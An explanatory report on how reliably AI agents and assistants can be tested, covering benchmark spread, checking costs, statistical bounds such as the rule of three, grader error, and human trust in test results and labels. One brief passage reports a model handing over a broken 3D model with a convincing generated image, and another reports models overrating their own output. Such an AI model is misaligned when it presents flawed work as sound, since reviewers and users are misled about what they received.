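| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 | Spring 2026 | Live conversations | Fabricated facts in a reply, according to a model | 0.3% |
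| Four AI assistants | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 answers about news | Significant problem, according to a journalist | 45% |
| Three legal research tools | 2024 | Just over 200 questions | False statement of law or unsupportive source | 17% to 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra in five harnesses | November to December 2026 | 100 everyday tasks | Any requirement missed | 37.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | About 150 professional tasks | Less than full credit | 76.0% |
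| Fable 5 in Claude Code | July 2026 | Freelance projects | Worse than the professional's work | 84.2% |
| Six models at Epoch | November 2026 | Epoch's own work | Below the standard for employees | 100% |

Model quality explains only part of this spread. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% on ShellBench. In October it met 65% of Epoch's requirements, but Epoch would not have accepted any of its work unchanged. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A buyer could take any of these results as the model's success rate, and their view of how far to rely on it would depend heavily on which one they chose.

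Measured failure rates depend on both the difficulty of the task and the strictness of the standard, and the two effects are hard to separate. Freelance projects are harder than choosing a restaurant, but to pass in the Remote Labor Index, work must also be as good as a professional's, while a customer might accept something slightly worse for a much lower price. On the restaurant task, changing only the standard lowered the success rate from 98% to 26%.

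Measured failure rates also depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models it was much too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human graders passed 6.3%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model along with a convincing picture from an image generator. A judge that looked only at the picture would have missed the fault.

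A product's settings can matter as much as its version. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest effort level and 66.4% at its highest. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% in one harness and 64.7% in another.

### What checking costs

All the task tests measure an agent's output before any user checks it. If an agent fails 40% of the time and the person checking its work catches and corrects 80% of the failures, 8% of the finished work is wrong. This is one reason people can find a product useful despite a failure rate that would be intolerable in a driverless car, where a passenger can't check each turn before the car makes it.

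Sehwag recommends using agents in this way. She told Human Resources Director that a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help if a person still reviews the result. Whether it does depends on the time needed to check the work, *c*, and to repair it after a failure, *f*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average human time per task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the person would need 30 minutes to do the task alone, and repairing a failed attempt takes 20.

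| Success rate | Checking takes 5 minutes | Checking takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 60% | 13 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |

When checking is quick, even an agent that never meets the standard saves five minutes, because repairing its draft is easier than starting from scratch. An agent can therefore still be useful despite Epoch's 100% failure rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but is slow to check saves less time than one that succeeds 60% of the time and is easy to check. Requiring sources, as ShellBench does, therefore has a practical benefit, because a recommendation that names its evidence takes less time to verify.

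People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

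Correcting the AI's work contributed to the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The trial used tools from early 2025, and today's agents are far more capable, so the 19% slowdown can't be used to estimate the effect of current products. Experts working on familiar code also have the least to gain from help. Programmers may have kept misjudging the tools' effect on their speed after the slowdown ended, because faster tools don't make the time spent checking any easier to notice.

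Errors may also become harder to find as agents improve. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. A reviewer can spot an invented court case by looking it up, but only someone who could have designed an experiment can notice that its setup produced its main result. In the formula, *p* rises with each new model, but *c* may rise as well.

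Having another model do the checking would save much of this time if it worked. A critic agent did improve results on the Remote Labor Index, but the automated judge scored work too highly, which suggests that models still miss faults a client would notice. In Hong's November test, models rated their own output above better work by people. For now, a company that wants to know how much an agent saves has to time its own staff, including the time they spend checking work that turns out to be fine.

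## How much testing would justify high confidence?

A shop that wants to stop checking its refund agent's work needs evidence that the agent rarely fails. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 test requests without a mistake. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails on average once in 2,000 requests would pass the same test about 61% of the time.

If the agent fails each request with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

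(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system passes all *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, so a shop with 1,000 requests a day can't rule out an average of three mistakes a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.74/*n*, and the shop needs about 474,000 trials.

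The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is below the limit, which also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to eight public test suites, most of which measure whether a model produces harmful output. A clean result on the 520 prompts of one suite, AdvBench, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get that clean result 59% of the time. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, which takes 299 clean trials, but none has the 2,995 prompts needed to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

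### What weakens the bound

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. If the prompts come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 1,000 refund requests in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 294 independent requests, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for rare failures.

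Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. For its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that this is a rate per prompt, while users receive individual answers. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Sampling only one answer per prompt can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts.

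Grader errors matter more as failures become rarer. If a grader misses half of all failures, a clean report on 1,000 trials supports a limit of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. False alarms distort the count in the other direction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that covers both:

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

TPR is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of good answers that it flags. If 0.1% of answers are real failures, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags about 11 answers in 1,000, of which about one is a real failure. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the failures that the grader missed.

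*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the grader's error rates from human-labelled answers, then correcting the score. The rule of three applies here too, so a grader that catches all of 30 known failures could still miss up to about 10% of failures in general. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a grader's error rates can depend on the kind of work it grades, so a company can't assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another.

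The bound also applies only to the version the shop tested, on requests like those in the test. If all the failures occur on requests that the test rarely includes, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fix may introduce a new fault of any size. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A company that updated its agent weekly and relied on counting alone would need 300,000 clean trials every week to keep claiming at most one failure in 100,000.

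At ten seconds per trial, 100 copies of the agent could run 300,000 trials in about eight hours. Finding 300,000 realistic requests with known correct outcomes is much harder. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar change in conventional software over the previous 20 years. Cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt became whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that checked the answers.

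### Margins of error on benchmark scores

When a system fails fairly often, evaluators can estimate its failure rate directly. For a score of *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). A score of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points and a 95% margin of error 1.96 times as large, or about 2.6 points. The model's score on a very large set of similar questions could therefore plausibly be from 87.4% to 92.6%.

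On a 500-question test, a model that scores 92% is ten questions ahead of one that scores 90%. If the two models had answered different sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, and the lead could easily be luck. Usually they answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead.

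| Questions only the leader got right | Questions only the other model got right | Lead | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 1.7 points |
| 35 | 25 | 2 points | 3.0 points |

The two scores alone don't show which row applies, so a buyer needs the results for each question. Even then, the margin doesn't account for errors in the answer key or for test questions that differ from the buyer's own work.

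Comparing rates of rare failures takes many more trials than comparing accuracy. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful output from 1% to 0.5%. When a model gets a perfect score, the standard-error formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, so evaluators use the rule of three instead.

### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

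Aircraft designers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a highly reliable system directly. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

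Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each fix. For one of them, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

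Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no other information should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, an observer needs a billion hours of failure-free operation, or strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

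These arguments concern extreme targets and evidence from testing alone. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers could verify a system that receives one input a day if each test took a tenth of a second, because the whole test would take 1.3 years. A refund agent is closer to that case than to a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, and the shop would accept a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

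Regulators mostly responded by asking for good engineering practice. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, advises stricter methods for more critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still didn't agree on what following the standard showed about a finished system. The industry had also collected little evidence on how well the recommended methods work, such as how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

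### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

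A fleet that sometimes has fatal crashes needs much longer testing. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If its true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving, to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. Because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles.

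*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and it proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection has little effect on Kalra and Paddock's figures, because their 275 million miles comes from an exact calculation and the two larger figures each assume nearly 100 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work.

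Companies put cars on the road before anyone could tell how their death rate compared with that of human drivers, and counted crashes in service. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were enough to compare injury rates, but at the average American rate, that distance would produce only about 0.6 deaths. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot schemes in which companies, insurers, government and consumers would share liability, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived.

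### Evidence from a system's design

Counting failures relies only on a product's observed behaviour. Someone who can inspect how the product works may be able to rule out a failure without waiting to see whether it happens. Suppose the refund agent can send money only through a short program that rejects any payment above £50. The agent then can't make a £5,000 payment however it behaves, and engineers can check a short program far more thoroughly than a model.

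This structural argument assumes that the program is correct and that the agent has no other way to send money. A mathematical proof wouldn't remove the second assumption, because proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini observe. That description might omit a forgotten administrator password. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, therefore advise engineers to plan for this kind of analysis from the start by keeping the number of interacting parts small and their behaviour simple.

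Adding a second check helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose two checkers each miss one bad refund in 1,000, and all the misses come from the hardest 1% of bad refunds, where each checker misses 10%. Even if they err independently on those cases, both will miss one bad refund in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), rather than the one in a million that multiplying their overall rates gives. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, a second version improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

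Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid measuring this dependence. They build on an approach that pairs a complex, highly reliable system with a second one simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the first fails once in 1,000 uses and engineers are 95% sure that the second is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000, provided the 95% is justified.

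A safety case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The shop might argue that the cap prevents large losses, that testing shows that small ones are rare, and that staff would notice a sudden surge. In doing so, it assumes that it has thought of every important way to lose money. It also needs to account for doubt about each step. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the three claims and the argument needs them all, its confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 85%.

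### Limiting harm, releasing in stages and using past experience

Capping the loss from each mistake at £50 also makes a weak test result more useful. With 1,000 refunds a day and an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, the shop can expect to lose at most about £150 a day. This estimate assumes that mistakes happen independently. A fraudster who finds a phrase that always works could claim £50 a thousand times, so the shop also needs a limit on total payments.

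Staged release turns early use into further evidence. After *n* clean cases the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so the shop should expect at most three failures over the next *n* cases, whether *n* is 1,000 or a million. A company can therefore keep doubling the scale of its release without risking many failures at once, provided that each stage is clean. This works only if early users resemble later ones and the company notices failures in time to stop. Overpaid customers seldom complain, so the shop would have to audit a sample of payments. Staged release also doesn't protect against a failure that is intolerable even once.

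Experience with similar systems can justify some confidence before testing begins, if the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software. Even with such a measure, a short record of success wouldn't justify much confidence. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, well short of what a critical system needs. AI products may be harder to judge by their earlier versions, since a one-line change to Claude Code's instructions made it worse at coding.

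A well-aimed test can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine ones. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators would need about 4,400 responses without harm to get the same ninefold drop in the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%. To know that an attack is this effective, evaluators have to try it on a model known to be unsafe and assume that the model under test would respond similarly.

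### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation makes test requests more realistic, but it too loses precision when failures are very rare, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). A test can also contain near misses, where a request got a harmless answer but could have led to a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by estimating the probability that it leads to a harmful answer, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. They estimate this "elicitation probability" either by sampling many answers or from the model's own word probabilities.

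Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the riskiest requests in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the threshold such that only one request in *n* has a higher elicitation probability. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

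Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so making requests ten times rarer multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the logarithm is −5.2 for one request in 10,000 and −3.9 for one in 100,000, which correspond to chances of 0.6% and 2%. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no harmful answers could still learn that the worst of 100,000 would probably produce one about once in every 50 attempts.

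Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

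The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. They also assume that the riskiest requests in the test belong to the same family as the riskiest in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses what happens when this second assumption fails. If one request in 100,000 is of a different and more dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none, and then no curve fitted to the test can reveal the danger. A million requests in use will almost certainly contain some. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, when new requests can correct them.

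### When can a finite set of tests justify a general claim?

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that the amount of testing needed depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about every case.

For averages, the difficulty is that a product may serve many settings. If a shop operates in *m* countries whose requests have nothing in common, it needs about *m* times as many tests as for one country. If the countries get the same kinds of request in different proportions, it can run one shared test and reweight the results for each country. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

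(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ) / ε²

is then enough to estimate every country's failure rate to within ε, with a chance of at most δ that any estimate is further out. *V* measures how far the countries' requests differ from the best shared test. If gift cards make up 10% of requests in one country and 30% in another, a shared test with 20% gives a *V* of at most 0.06, so the second country costs almost nothing extra. If *m* countries have no requests in common, *V* is *m* − 1 and the saving disappears. The shop also has to know each country's mix of requests in advance.

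Claims about every case are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator estimating, to within *M*, how many of a program's 2ⁿ possible inputs it gets wrong. They compare a perfect program with one that fails only on a randomly placed block of 2*M* + 1 inputs. If the evaluator runs *T* tests, and *T*(2*M* + 1) is no more than a quarter of all the inputs, there is at least a 75% chance that every test misses the block. When that happens, the evaluator can't tell the two programs apart, and any estimate will be wrong by more than *M* for at least one of them. With 2⁴⁰ inputs, about a trillion, and an *M* of 1,000, 137 million tests are too few.

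The faulty program in this example fails on about two inputs in a billion, so most users would never notice. The result matters when an attacker searches for the bad inputs or when a single failure would be a disaster. It is also a worst-case result, which Wu and colleagues prove for simple logical circuits. They expect something similar for neural networks, but they don't show that real models fail in this way.

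Knowing more about the program can remove the difficulty. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that compute parity, meaning whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity programs disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models, where a correct answer to one question puts no firm limit on the chance of failing the next.

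### A low-stakes assistant and an agent with irreversible errors

Suppose an assistant drafts emails that its user reads before sending. A good draft saves £2 worth of time and a bad one wastes £20 worth, so the assistant is worth using if it fails less than about 9% of the time. If it fails on 25 of 500 representative requests, its estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points, which is enough evidence to release it. Users will notice most of the remaining mistakes, and the company can repeat the test after each update at little cost.

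An agent that maintains a company's database might save £5 per session, but cost £1 million if it permanently deletes the data. It breaks even at one deletion in about 200,000 sessions. In general, if success is worth *B* and a much larger loss is *L*, the break-even failure rate is about *B*/*L*, and the number of clean trials needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence is about

3*L* / *B*

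For the database agent, that is 600,000 sessions for every version. If the company keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, and restoring it costs £1,000, the requirement falls to 600 sessions, though the company must also test that the backup works.

High confidence requires even more testing when an agent can keep trying after it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps and a test in which an agent fails all ten attempts at each step. If the agent must start over after every failure in deployment, this result gives 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the result gives the same confidence for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed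 at a step in deployment than in the test.

Some failures can't be undone, such as leaking a medical record or giving a patient a fatal dose. If no feasible test can show that such failures are rare enough, the company can require a person to approve each irreversible action or keep the agent from taking those actions. It could also release the agent and accept the risk. Littlewood and Strigini argue that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a social and political choice, and that nobody should present that decision as something the tests have proved.

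## Do people judge a product better when they see how it was tested?

A company can publish its test results and let users decide when to rely on its product, but this helps only if the results lead users to make better decisions. For example, staff who review a refund agent's proposals should approve more of the correct ones or catch more of the mistakes after they see its test results. Experiments on this question measure three outcomes, and a way of showing test results that improves one outcome can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

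### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers usually measure reported trust with rating scales, and reliance by how often people follow a system's advice. Whether that reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice was right, which takes two rates to describe:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds and 900 are right. If a reviewer rejects one of the 100 wrong proposals, the customer gets the right sum, but rejecting any of the other 900 leaves the customer with the wrong sum.

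| Reviewer | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Agreement with the agent | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Rejects a random tenth | 810 | 90 | 90% | 82% |
| Rejects mostly mistakes | 880 | 20 | 90% | 96% |

The last two reviewers agree with the agent equally often and might give it the same trust rating, so only the two rates show that one of them can recognise the agent's mistakes.

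Researchers need to know which advice was wrong to calculate these rates, so they usually ask questions with known answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it reached participants' finished work. This detects errors that people absorb without making a yes-or-no decision about them.

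### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the standard experiments on how a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each participant made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some participants saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. The model's predictions were the same in every group.

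After 20 predictions, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. They then made 20 more predictions.

Before that screen, participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After the screen, it explained only 1.4%. For reported trust, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference, though the stakes were still low.

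Participants were right not to discard the stated figure completely. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right, so an observed accuracy of 80% is only weak evidence against the claim.

In a second experiment, 757 participants were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. When the observed accuracy was 55%, the stated figure no longer had a significant effect. That response was reasonable too, because a model with 90% accuracy would score that low only about once in 17,000 sets of 20. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the higher figure still increased reliance after participants had seen the model score 55%. Some people evidently kept believing the stated accuracy even though the evidence made it very unlikely.

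These experiments show that people respond to both kinds of evidence, but not that their reliance became more appropriate, because the measures count following a wrong prediction the same as following a right one. Participants also saw on a screen how often the model had been right, information that someone asking a chatbot about a medicine may never get.

Even a low accuracy figure can increase trust in a model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception with a model's help trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, the 50% figure had almost no effect. People may have taken the percentage alone as a sign that someone had checked the model, regardless of the result.

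### Choosing among products

Test scores may be more useful for choosing a product than for judging its individual answers. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some of the AI systems were "lemons", meaning low-quality products that buyers can't easily tell from good ones. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten systems.

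Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well the system would generalise. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only accuracy, and another group, in a market with many low-quality systems, saw both.

Without accuracy scores, participants delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they corrected this only slightly over the ten rounds. Seeing the scores did not change how often participants delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset twice as many lemons, although it was smaller when most systems were lemons.

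Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems but used the good ones too little. They delegated only about 58% of the predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating. Better information can therefore steer people away from bad products and still leave them underusing good ones. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as a possible reason for the underuse.

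This is some of the best evidence for publishing test results, because only the information about the systems changed. But the scores were accurate, easy to compare and displayed next to the choice. Real developers can choose which benchmarks to advertise, and their scores often come from tasks unlike the buyer's.

### Certification labels

A label gives people a verdict instead of test results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about an existing certificate called the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the systems again as if the systems had earned it.

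| Rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The effects were small for low-stakes uses and medium for high-stakes ones. Participants gave opinions about imaginary products they never used, so the survey didn't measure reliance. No comparison group rated the products twice without a label, so some of the increase may come from people giving the answer the researchers seemed to expect.

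*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants wanted seals that verify the system more than any other kind, but understood them the least.

A label's effect may also fade with use, as the effect of stated accuracy did. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before participants used a system for identifying bacterial infestations. After they used it, the system's reliability mattered most, and people were more disappointed by a certified system that performed badly. The summary also reports that certification led people to follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often. But appropriate reliance also requires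 rejecting incorrect advice, and people who follow all advice more often will also follow more of the correct advice.

### When better evidence should lower trust

Honest test results leave average confidence unchanged, so a label that raises trust in the products that carry it is informative only if it also lowers trust in the products without it. Yet studies of labels often treat an increase in trust as a success.

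Scharowski and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate a system that had failed the audit, so their survey can't show whether the label helps people tell good products from bad ones. A rise in average trust could be justified if people had previously underestimated AI products. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with how the products performed.

Lower reported trust isn't enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot. Participants saw either no label, a notice that it was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the possible effects of sycophancy.

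The two sycophancy warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15, so the fall in performance trust was below their threshold. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. A company that measured only trust might have missed this and concluded that its warning protected users.

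### Confidence displays

A test result describes a product's average performance, but users have to judge one answer at a time. Confidence displays are meant to help by showing how likely each answer is to be right.

The value of an AI system's confidence scores depends on whether they are accurate. In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system whose confidence scores were either well calibrated or miscalibrated. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that better measurement can help users, though a logic puzzle gives people more chance to check an answer than many real questions do.

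Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the confidence signals that language models currently produce. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with high uncertainty.

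- Shading on words made people agree with the model more.
- A score for the whole answer left agreement unchanged but reduced people's confidence in their own answers.
- Scores for each step also reduced people's confidence, and made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers kept overconfident scores because real models produce them, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore accurate scores. The drop in checking is also a concern. People may have treated the step-by-step scores as a substitute for outside evidence, even though the same model produced both the scores and the answers.

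### Explanations

Explanations often make people rely on a model more without helping them recognise its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a model's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance mostly on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not improve.

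In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles with explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. When they instead saw the predicted probabilities, they agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21 for agreement and 0.055 for recovery).

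If the rates hold, which display is better depends on how accurate the AI is. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, people would decide correctly 60% of the time when shown probabilities and 57% when shown explanations. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, those figures would be 72% and 77%. Both are well below the 90% that people would get by always following the AI, so under-reliance becomes the more harmful mistake as a product improves. In the experiment, most of the improvement came from the prediction itself. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with any of the four kinds of support.

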